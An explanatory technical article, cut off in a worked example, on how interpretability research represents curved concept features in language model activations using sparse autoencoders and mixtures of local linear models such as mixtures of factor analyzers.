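# Mixtures of local linear models for curved features in neural networks

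## What is a curved feature, and when is a single flat model not enough?

A mixture of local linear models is a statistical model that covers a curved cloud of data points with many small flat patches, each with its own centre and a few axes. The idea dates from the 1990s. In 2026, researchers in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent, fitted large mixtures of this kind to language models. They did so because some concepts in those models seem to lie along curves, while the field's usual tools are designed to find straight lines.

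### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through its layers. Each layer computes an output from the list and adds it to the list. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments below, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

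Most interpretability research has assumed that concepts are directions in this space. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) splits this "linear representation hypothesis" into two claims. The first is that each concept lies along a single line, with distance along the line giving its strength. The second is that an activation is the sum of a few such concepts from a very large set. The second claim relies on superposition: a 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and concepts interfere with each other only slightly as long as few are active at once.

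A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns both claims into a training objective. In the formulation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, training looks for the W and D that

minimise ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), where z = ReLU(xW).

Here x is the activation, each row of D is a direction of length one, and z lists how strongly each direction is present. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no strength is negative. R(z), weighted by λ, penalizes using many directions at once. A latent is one direction and its strength. The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B have 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Most of these autoencoders use 64 to 256 latents to rebuild an activation.

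### Days, years and colours

The first of the two claims fails for some concepts. Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by how similar their directions were, then looked at the activations that each group reconstructed. In both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, one group had the days of the week arranged in calendar order around a circle, and another had the same arrangement for the months. GPT-2 small also had an arc of twentieth-century years.

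Under a test from Engels and colleagues, a circle in a plane counts as a single two-dimensional feature rather than two ordinary features, one per axis. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation makes its two coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or splits it into parts that never occur together, like a separate direction for each breed of dog. On a circle, one coordinate determines the other up to its sign however the axes are rotated, so the circle can't be split into two independent features. Real data satisfy these definitions only to a degree, but the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 in GPT-2 on a combined score. The paper leaves open why so few other interpretable examples turned up.

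Later work has found more complex shapes. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differ only in one value and collected the activations at layer 19 of 32. For 199 different years, the points trace a helix. For about 900 colours, each given by its hexadecimal code, they lie on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface where hue varies around the bowl and lightness is the other coordinate. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes 38 night-sky objects arranged on a sphere inside Mistral Large 2. These findings are consistent with the second claim, that activations are sums. Bhalla and colleagues keep that claim but replace each line with a curve or surface, so an activation becomes a sum of points, one from each of the few shapes involved.

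### Two kinds of dimension

A manifold is a set of points that looks flat when viewed closely enough, as a short piece of a circle looks like a straight segment and a small piece of a sphere looks like a disc. A curved feature is a concept whose values lie along a manifold that bends. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word "manifold" is partly "hope" when applied to language models, since nobody has shown that the activations meet the strict definition.

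A curved feature has an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension, which people often confuse. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes them for brain recordings, where the same confusion had arisen. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to specify a point on the shape. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of flat space that the shape takes up. A flat ring has intrinsic dimension one, because an angle is enough to specify any point on it, and embedding dimension two. Warping the ring like a twisted elastic band leaves its intrinsic dimension at one but raises its embedding dimension to three or more.

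With noisy data, the embedding dimension depends on a chosen cutoff. Researchers usually estimate it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular axes in order of how much the data vary along them. The embedding dimension is then the number of axes needed to account for a chosen share of the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80% as a common choice.

A smooth curve or surface has a tangent plane at every point. This is the flat space that touches the shape there and has the same intrinsic dimension, so it is a line for a curve and an ordinary plane for a surface. A chart is an invertible map that gives flat coordinates to one region of a manifold. An atlas is a set of charts that together cover the manifold, with rules for translating coordinates where two charts overlap. In a mixture of local linear models, each component is a chart, a flat patch with a centre and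 a few axes that lies close to a tangent plane if the fit is good.

A circle needs more than one chart if each chart has only one coordinate. For example, a single number that tracks the day of the week has to jump somewhere, such as from 7 on Sunday back to 1 on Monday. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics* (2021) explains that an autoencoder with a single chart can reduce a circle in three-dimensional space to two coordinates but never to one, even with more data or a bigger network.

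### Does the model use the curve?

A circle in a plot could be a by-product of the training text that plays no part in the model's computation. Engels and colleagues tested this on prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answers 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict a position on the circle from the activation at the word "Monday". They then replaced that position with another day's and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions across the entire disc, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

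This shows that the positions of the seven days matter, but the evidence is mixed on whether the stretches between them mean anything.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged the layer-28 activations of Llama-3.1-8B over prompts with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points taken in order along the curve. Between Monday and Thursday, the probability moved steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line between the same endpoints, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and at times unrelated words became more probable than any day of the week. Distance along the curve also tracked how different the model's natural outputs were more closely than straight-line distance did, with correlations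 of 0.99 against 0.89 for weekdays and 0.89 against 0.53 for months. Bhalla and colleagues also saw smooth changes at layer 19, for temperatures and colours as well as days. Their path was a chain of straight segments between neighbouring averages, which is a crude version of covering a curve with flat pieces.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reached a different conclusion about the weekdays. When they steered around the same sort of ring at layer 2 of the same model, the output changed little near each day, then switched rapidly on the way to the next. The response was smooth only when they steered at layer 28, close to the output, where a blend of two activations turns more or less directly into a blend of two predictions. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced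 such shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

On balance, the weekday ring looks more like seven separate places arranged in a circle than a continuous curve, at least in the earlier layers. If so, it is a poor test of any method for curves, because seven centres would describe it well and there would be no structure between them to preserve. But weekdays take only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues did not test concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

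*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a better example, from a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model counts the characters in the current line, and the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a long, twisting curve. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count, within a subspace of only six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting the top principal components of the count greatly increased line-breaking errors, while deleting three random dimensions had almost no effect.

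### When one flat model is enough

None of this yet calls for charts. Write a circle of radius r around a centre c as

x = c + r cos(θ) u + r sin(θ) v,

where u and v are two perpendicular directions of length one. Every point on it is the centre plus some amount of u plus some amount of v. A single linear model with one centre and two axes therefore reproduces the circle with no error at all, and cutting it into patches can't improve on that. Engels and colleagues make the related point that their circles are still "linear" in one sense, since each sits in a low-dimensional flat subspace. What counts for a flat model is the embedding dimension. However much a feature curves, one flat model with that many axes holds all of it.

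Curved features in real models tend to occupy more dimensions than the usual plots show. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) replotted the weekday and month loops from Mistral 7B with a third principal component and found that the loops weave up and down along it, which the usual two-dimensional plot hides. The character-count curve needs six components to capture 95% of the variance in its averages. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fit numbers with a generalised helix that has periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. This helix has nine dimensions, two for each period and one for the size of the number.

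Bending a one-dimensional quantity through so many dimensions can help a network in two ways. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a separate direction for each of 150 counts would waste space, while a single line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart, and that a rippling curve is the best compromise. Modell and colleagues point to the wider range of functions the next layer can compute. Much of a layer's computation consists of weighted sums of its inputs, and a weighted sum can recover only the value z itself, up to scale, from a point on a straight line. If the curve also has coordinates proportional to z², z³ and so on, weighted sums can produce any polynomial up to the highest power included, though each power requires roughly one more dimension.

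Six or nine axes are still not many, and a single flat model could contain either curve. But it uses six coordinates to represent one number, and nearly all combinations of those coordinates correspond to no count. The plane of the weekday circle has the same defect on a smaller scale. If one fits a single Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, to points spread evenly around a circle, its peak falls at the centre, where there are no points. Wurgaft and colleagues' straight-line steering went wrong in this kind of empty interior. Describing a feature that has one degree of freedom with one coordinate requires following the curve, and short flat pieces are the simplest way to do that. Adding more axes doesn't help. Whitney's classical theorem, cited in *Manifold learning* (2023), that every manifold of dimension d fits into a space of 2d dimensions doesn't help either, because it allows the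 map to bend the shape, which a linear model cannot do.

Charts are also useful because different regions of activation space vary in different ways. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures of factor analyzers, a probabilistic kind of local linear model, to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region in Llama covers films, and its axes separate genres. Another centres on the single token "National", and its axes follow the context in which the word appears. There is no reason to expect the film axes to be meaningful near "National". The largest mixtures have ten axes in each of 32,000 regions, or 320,000 in total, while Llama's activation space has only 4,096 independent directions. A single flat model could not keep all these axes separate, so each set has to be tied to its own region.

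This is probably the strongest practical argument for the method, but it has a drawback for curved features. A mixture by construction cuts a long curve into pieces, each with its own centre and coordinates, and *Topologically-Informed Atlas Learning* (2021) notes that points can be compared directly only within a single chart. Sparse autoencoders already tend to fragment a curve across many latents that each respond to part of it. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares these latents to blind men feeling an elephant. Do charts keep a feature such as the year in one piece, or do they only break it up differently?

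## How does a sparse autoencoder represent a curved feature?

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the points on a curve quite accurately using only straight directions. Autoencoders differ in how they divide the curve among their latents, and charts are worth using only if they divide it better.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In capture, a small fixed group of latents rebuilds the whole feature. An autoencoder captures a feature M to within ε if it has a set S of latents, no larger than M's embedding dimension, such that

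‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on M, with the sum running over the latents in S.

Here zᵢ(x) is the strength of latent i and Dᵢ is its direction. The latents in S work as axes, and moving along the curve changes only their strengths. The limit on the size of S is more restrictive because strengths can't be negative. Two latents reach only the wedge between their directions, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three.

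The other two arrangements, shattering and dilution, are both forms of tiling. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve with little overlap, so moving along the curve switches one latent off and the next one on. The number of latents grows with the size of the feature, regardless of its embedding dimension. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, many of them redundant, and the active set changes gradually along the curve. The total number of latents is often about ten times the embedding dimension. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the worst case for interpretation because the latents form neither a compact set of axes nor a clear list of parts.

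Capture is also provably possible when k latents exactly span the feature's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions. A dictionary that tiles a curve finely breaks the similarity condition, because latents for neighbouring stretches point in similar directions. The proof replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure for choosing latents, so it shows that a suitable dictionary permits capture, but not that training will produce one.

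### A test on known shapes

To see which arrangement training produces, Bhalla and colleagues generated data from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six variants of each, placed the resulting 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space, and rescaled them to the same average size. Each test point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise.

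The researchers then trained TopK autoencoders, which keep only the K most active latents for each input and set the rest to zero. Each autoencoder had 512 latents, and K ranged from 3 to 25. For each shape, the researchers picked latents one at a time, always choosing the one whose direction explained the most remaining variance, and scored how well the chosen latents alone reconstructed the shape. The latents captured the shape if they scored near 1 and there were no more of them than the shape's embedding dimension.

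The score peaked near K = 4. At smaller K, unrelated shapes shared latents, and at much larger K, many redundant latents were active at each point.

The peak at K = 4 is puzzling. Each data point contains four shapes, so K = 4 allows one active latent per shape, but the shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6. Spanning all four at once would take ten or more active latents. Probably no value of K captures the shapes completely, and K = 4 comes closest. A separate analysis of which latents are active together found the clearest groups at K between about 8 and 16, which is more consistent with needing ten or more. The test is easier than a real model in one respect, because the 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total and so just fit into the 128 available.

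### Years, weekdays and temperatures in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues next trained 25 autoencoders of five types on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. The standard type penalises the sum of the latents' strengths, JumpReLU zeroes any score below a threshold, and BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch. The other two types are TopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested groups of latents. The analysis covered only the 16 autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance.

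The researchers repeated their selection procedure on real concepts, including years, colours, ages and temperatures. On average, the variance explained kept rising as they added latents and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. Some of this excess, perhaps a factor of two, could arise because strengths cannot be negative, so the behaviour of single latents is more direct evidence of tiling.

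Most of the top latents for calendar years had smooth, localized tuning curves, meaning that each latent's strength rose and fell over a limited range of years. These ranges overlapped. Most autoencoders had some latents for the decade and others for the final digit. A final-digit latent became active once every ten years, so it covered about 20 separate places on the curve across the 199 years in the test, rather than one patch. This suggests that the model represents years partly through their digits, which a description of the feature as one smooth curve would miss.

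Each weekday also had its own latents, but here tiling may be the right description. Gupta and colleagues examined 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and found activations in seven clusters, with none in the arcs between them. The stable region around each day also stretched outwards from the centre. A latent represents a direction with a variable strength, so seven latents would describe this arrangement well.

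Temperature is a better example of the drawbacks of tiling. Goodfire describes one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the range and another for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the two latents belong to a single scale. Bhalla and colleagues add that steering with one such latent pushes an activation off the curve instead of along it.

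They also offer an explanation for the known problem that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different latents. If a curve can be cut in many equally good ways, each training run may cut it differently. In their comparison, the directions that different autoencoders learned matched only weakly, but the patterns of latent activity on activations from a single concept matched closely. The autoencoders seem to represent the same curve but cut it in different places.

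### The character count

The clearest natural case of tiling is the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues found it using a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten latents tracked the number of characters in the line. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Latents for higher counts were active over wider ranges.

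Two or three of the ten latents were active at a time. Combining them closely reproduced the average activations for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions. Ten latents is not many for a curve that spans six dimensions, but they tile the curve rather than capture it, because no fixed group stays active along its whole length.

The researchers found the curve through the latents. They had first tried probes alone and made little progress, because they were testing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The latents were confusing too, because dozens seemed to be vaguely about line breaks. Their roles became clear only on synthetic text with controlled line widths.

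Gurnee and colleagues found the computation easier to describe once they had the whole curve. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, compares the current count with the width of earlier lines. In effect, it rotates the curve for one quantity so that it matches the curve for the other when the count is slightly less than the width. Describing this step with latents requires a table of interactions between pairs of latents. They call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

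T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern with public autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The 20 latents that varied most with position peaked at positions spread over almost the full range from 0 to 149, and the span of the selected latents' directions contained nearly the whole curve. Automatically generated labels often failed to describe what these latents responded to, so someone who relied on the labels might never learn that the model counts characters.

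### Why training favours tiling

Tiling lowers the training loss. Engels and colleagues outlined the argument for this. If only two latents spanned a circle, both would have to be active nearly all the time, which would increase the sparsity penalty. A larger set of latents, each active less often, gives a lower loss.

Suppose the penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths, and four latents point both ways along the two axes of a circle of radius one. A point halfway between two neighboring latents needs a strength of 0.71 on each, for a total of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced latents, a point halfway between two neighbors needs a total of 1.08, and with 24 it needs 1.01. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports that the loss of autoencoders trained on a circle kept falling slightly until they had dozens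 of latents.

Those latents are then unavailable for anything else. Michaud and colleagues treat training as the division of a budget. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and contributes a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when nᵢ latents cover it, the best autoencoder with N latents will

minimise Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N.

This assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, neither of which holds exactly in practice. For a feature that is simply present or absent, a second latent doesn't reduce the loss any further than the first. If all features were like that, N latents would cover the N most frequent ones. But for a curved feature, each extra latent reduces the loss a little more. If the curved feature is very common, that small reduction can be larger than the reduction from giving a rare feature its first latent.

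The number of features a sparse autoencoder discovers depends on how quickly feature frequency falls with rank and how quickly the loss on a feature falls as more latents represent it. Suppose the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature represented by n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the number of features discovered per latent shrinks towards zero. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve whose loss fell slowly, and all the others were simple. An autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

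Nobody knows whether real autoencoders behave this way. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. They speculate that α might lie between 0.07 and 0.34, by analogy with the rate at which language models improve with size, which would be the bad case. Their other estimate of α, 0.5 to 0.7, appears to contain an error. They derived it from the slopes at which latent activity falls with rank, −0.57 to −0.74, but under the formula above, slopes that shallow would make α negative, which is the harmless case.

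The best evidence against runaway tiling comes from the same paper. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, adding latents beyond about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, stopped reducing the loss. This is probably because a latent becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. A distant point at the wrong angle can pass the same threshold as a near point at the right one, so a latent can't easily respond only to a narrow range of angles. Michaud and colleagues consider variation in distance more realistic than a hollow shape.

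Evidence from trained models also suggests that sparse autoencoders tile curves without using most of their latents to do so. Very fine tiling would require many latents to have a nearly identical neighbour, but few did in public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found very similar ranges for the character-count latents in each. Some latents did split further, but by line width, so that three covered roughly the same 20 to 45 characters and responded differently to different widths.

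### Finding the latents that belong together

If a curve is spread over many latents, one remedy is to find those latents and study them together. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping latents with similar directions.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that similarity of direction is an unreliable guide to which latents represent the same feature. Latents that capture a feature may be nearly perpendicular, and latents that tile distant parts of a curve may point in different directions. The character-count latents illustrate the second problem. Neighbours have similar directions, latents further apart have negative similarity, and latents even further apart have positive similarity again.

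Their alternative looks at which latents are active together. For each activation, set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it isn't. The Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets, gives each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), with the first sum over pairs of latents.

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other when all the other latents are held fixed, and is zero exactly when there is no such dependence. It is therefore zero for two latents that tend to be active together only because each tends to be active with a third.

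The signs of the couplings between latents show how the autoencoder represents a feature. Capture gives positive couplings, because the whole group of latents is active at once. Shattering gives negative couplings, because one latent's activity excludes another's. Dilution gives a mixture of the two. The method therefore groups latents by the absolute size of their couplings, then checks that each group traces out a low-dimensional structure.

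The researchers compared five measures on colours, weekdays and temperatures, with three latents for each. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most cleanly. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them. The test used only nine latents, and the three chosen for a concept didn't have to be neighbours on the curve. Engels and colleagues' success with similarity doesn't contradict this result, because they could join distant latents through a chain of intermediate ones. Similarity can work when the tiling is fine enough to leave no gaps in the chain.

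The Ising method recovered groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole BatchTopK autoencoder. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct, and Bhalla and colleagues call the approach "a workaround, not a solution". The method also doesn't give a coordinate for each group, so someone still has to plot the group and recognise the scale.

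### The flat regions of an autoencoder

Autoencoders already divide activation space into flat pieces, as Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, show. Each latent computes a score wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is its encoder vector and bᵢ a constant. Take all the activations for which the same set S of latents is active. Within that region, the output is

x̂ = Σ (wᵢ·x + bᵢ)Dᵢ + c, with the sum over the latents in S,

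where c is a constant vector. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant, so the output stays on one flat piece with at most as many dimensions as S has latents. A different set of active latents gives a different affine map. This explains why the reconstructed curves in Llama look like chains of flat segments.

For TopK autoencoders, Budd and colleagues identify the exact pattern of regions. A Voronoi diagram divides space according to which of several centres is nearest. A power diagram does the same after subtracting a weight from each squared distance, which lets some centres claim more territory than others. Give latent i the centre wᵢ and the weight aᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖². Then

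‖x − wᵢ‖² − aᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so the K highest scores belong to the K nearest centres in this adjusted sense. The regions therefore form a K-th order power diagram, which has one cell for each possible set of K nearest centres. Conversely, for any such diagram, some TopK autoencoder has exactly those regions.

One of the Llama autoencoders has 32,768 latents with 64 active at a time, which allows about 10²⁰⁰ possible regions, one for each set of active latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained it on 500 million tokens, so nearly all of these regions contained no training data.

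Unlike charts, these regions all use the same dictionary. Crossing an ordinary boundary in a TopK autoencoder replaces one latent with another and leaves the other 63 active latents in place. The two latents have equal scores at the boundary, so the output jumps by that score times the difference between their directions. The jump is small if the two latents cover neighbouring stretches of a curve. JumpReLU autoencoders also jump at boundaries, while plain ReLU autoencoders are continuous.

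Sharing directions between regions makes a sparse autoencoder less accurate. Budd and colleagues prove that the best possible piecewise affine autoencoder gives each region its own centre and axes. But same-numbered coordinates in different regions are then unrelated, whereas a sparse autoencoder's latent keeps its direction wherever it is active. Mixtures of local linear models have axes that fit each region, but they lose these shared directions.

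## How does a mixture of local linear models work?

Every model in this family assigns each activation to a patch and then gives the activation's position on that patch. The models differ mainly in how they measure the distance from an activation to a patch. This choice determines which activations each patch covers.

### From centres to flats

The simplest mixture of local linear models is k-means clustering, which has k centres and no axes. It starts from a guess at the centres, assigns each data point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Budd and colleagues treat k-means as an autoencoder that encodes each point only as the number of its group. Every point in a group gets the same reconstruction, so a stretch of a curve that falls within one group is reconstructed as a single point.

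The k-flats algorithm replaces the centres with flats, which are lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and which need not pass through the origin. As Szlam and Sapiro define it in *Discriminative k-metrics* (2009), the algorithm looks for k flats of dimension q, and a division of the data into k groups, that

minimise Σ ‖x − Pⱼx‖², with the sum over all data points x.

Here j is the group that x belongs to, and Pⱼx is the closest point to x on flat j. The procedure alternates between two steps as in k-means, but it assigns each point to the nearest flat and then finds the best-fitting flat for each group. PCA gives that flat, which passes through the group's average and extends along its first q principal axes. *k-Plane Clustering* (Mangasarian and Bradley, 1998) gives a version for planes that stops after a finite number of steps. Like k-means, it finds only a local solution,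 so the result depends on the starting guess.

Szlam and Sapiro trace the idea to work on data compression. In *Fast Non-Linear Dimension Reduction*, Kambhatla and Leen encoded each point as the number of its region plus a few coordinates along that region's principal axes. They compared two ways of choosing the regions, by distance to a centre and by reconstruction error. When they compressed recordings of vowels from 32 numbers to two, the normalised error was 0.0060 for a single PCA, 0.0037 with regions chosen by distance and 0.0031 with regions chosen by reconstruction error. The best neural network autoencoder had an error of 0.0055 and took about 100 times as long to train as the most accurate local model. A network did better on images of faces, with an error of 0.052 against 0.099, but there were only 120 training images to divide among the regions. Local models performed better overall,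 as Kambhatla and Leen concluded in *Dimension Reduction by Local Principal Component Analysis* (1997).

Budd and colleagues' theorem shows that local PCA is the best piecewise affine autoencoder and gives the number of axes to keep in each region. If each coordinate used adds a penalty λ, the best code for a region keeps exactly the principal axes along which the region's variance exceeds λ. A region where the data vary in more directions therefore gets more axes. For simplicity, most of the models below use the same number in every region.

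Flats extend forever, which is a serious drawback for curved features. A flat that fits one part of a curved surface may also pass close to another part, and the algorithm then puts both parts in the same group. Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers*, showed this on a hemisphere covered by 12 planes. Even in the best of 100 runs, some planes covered regions that were not local. Such a group isn't a useful chart, because its coordinates don't describe one neighbourhood.

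### From flats to Gaussians

The remedy is to limit the extent of each patch, which requires a probability model. Hinton, Revow and Dayan (1995) partly did this in *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Mixtures of Linear Models*. They described each digit with ten "Gaussian pancakes", clouds of points that are wide in a few directions and thin in the rest. Different pancakes covered different styles of writing the same digit, and each needed fewer than 20 axes, although the images had 256 pixels.

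One version of their method assigned each image to the pancake that reconstructed it best. Another divided the image among the pancakes, giving pancake k the share

exp(−Eₖ²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ²/2σ²),

where Eₖ is the error when pancake k reconstructs the image. The number σ is the assumed thickness of a pancake, and the researchers had to choose it themselves. Position along the pancake didn't affect the share at all, so the pancakes were still endless.

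PCA alone can't fix this because it doesn't define a probability distribution. Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, point out that PCA treats every position along its axes as equally good, however distant. A density that stays constant over an infinite distance can't integrate to one.

Tipping and Bishop turned PCA into a probabilistic model. In their model, a data point starts at a centre, moves a random Gaussian amount along each of q axes, and then receives Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction. They fitted the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability density. The fitted axes span the same subspace as the first q principal axes, and the fitted σ² is the average variance in the directions left out. In a mixture of these models, each component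 has its own σ², estimated from the data, which determines how far its points spread outside its subspace.

The resulting squared distance from a point to a component has two parts:

E² = E²ᵢₙ + E²ᵣₑ꜀/σ².

Eᵣₑ꜀ is the reconstruction error, the distance from the point to the flat. Eᵢₙ is the distance from the centre within the flat, measured in standard deviations along each axis. The k-flats algorithm uses only the reconstruction error. Adding Eᵢₙ makes a point far from the flat's centre a poor fit, even if it lies on the flat.

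On the hemisphere, the mixture produced more compact regions than the method based on reconstruction error, which uses unbounded planes. That method reconstructed the training data better in four of six data sets, but the mixture did better on unseen parts of a photograph. Its error there was 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the method based on reconstruction error and 0.071 for a single PCA. Tipping and Bishop suspect that sharing points between components has a smoothing effect, because each set of axes also depends on points from neighbouring regions.

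The test closest to a curved feature used 500 noisy points along a three-dimensional spiral. Eight components with one axis each followed the curve and reached an average log-likelihood of −1.43 per point. Eight Gaussians whose axes had to line up with the coordinate axes reached only −2.72, because they couldn't tilt to match the curve.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) differs from Tipping and Bishop's model only in its noise. To generate a data point, the model picks component k with probability πₖ, the component's mixture weight, and computes

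x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

The vector μₖ is the component's centre. Each column of the matrix Wₖ is one axis, or loading. The vector z contains one random number per axis, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise ε is independent across the coordinates of x, and its variance can differ between them. The diagonal matrix Ψ contains these variances.

The points from component k form a Gaussian cloud with covariance

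Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ.

A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together, which fixes the size and tilt of the cloud. The first term stretches the cloud along the axes and the second gives it thickness. Adding up the components gives the density of the whole mixture,

p(x) = Σ πₖN(x | μₖ, Cₖ),

where N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) is the Gaussian density at x.

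This form keeps the model to a manageable size. An unrestricted covariance matrix for Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-number activations has about 8.4 million free entries, while ten loadings have 40,960 numbers in total. The 32,000-component mixture that Shafran and colleagues fitted to Llama has about 1.3 billion numbers in its loadings, whereas unrestricted covariances would have needed about 270 billion.

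The choice of noise also affects which changes of coordinates matter. Tipping and Bishop show that rescaling individual coordinates doesn't really change factor analysis, because the loadings and noise variances absorb the change, but rotating the whole space does. With equal noise in every direction, rescaling matters and rotation doesn't. It isn't obvious which is better for activations. Equal noise seems more natural if the individual coordinates have no special meaning. But if a few of them vary far more than the rest, diagonal noise can account for that without using up an axis in every component.

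Ghahramani and Hinton use one Ψ for all components, as do Shafran and colleagues. The original reason was that Ψ represented sensor noise, which should be the same everywhere. Activations don't come from a sensor, so here sharing Ψ is mostly a convenience. It gives every patch the same thickness and prevents a well-known failure of Gaussian mixtures, in which one component centres on a single data point and shrinks without limit, pushing the likelihood towards infinity.

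### Which component does a point belong to?

The responsibility of component k for an activation x is the probability that k produced x. By Bayes' rule, it is

Rₖ(x) = πₖN(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ).

The responsibilities for an activation add up to one, and they depend on each component's shape as well as its centre. For example, suppose two components in the plane have equal weights. Component A has centre (0, 0) and covariance diag(4.01, 0.01), meaning a variance of 4.01 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. Component B has centre (3, 1) and covariance diag(0.01, 4.01). Each has a single axis of length 2 and noise of variance 0.01, so both are long, thin ellipses, with A horizontal and B vertical.

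The point (2.5, 0) is 2.5 units from A's centre and only 1.1 units from B's, so k-means would assign it to B. The mixture compares densities instead. A Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−E²/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of the covariance, which measures the cloud's volume. The determinants of A and B are equal, so only the squared distances matter:

A: 2.5²/4.01 + 0²/0.01 = 1.56

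B: 0.5²/0.01 + 1²/4.01 = 25.25

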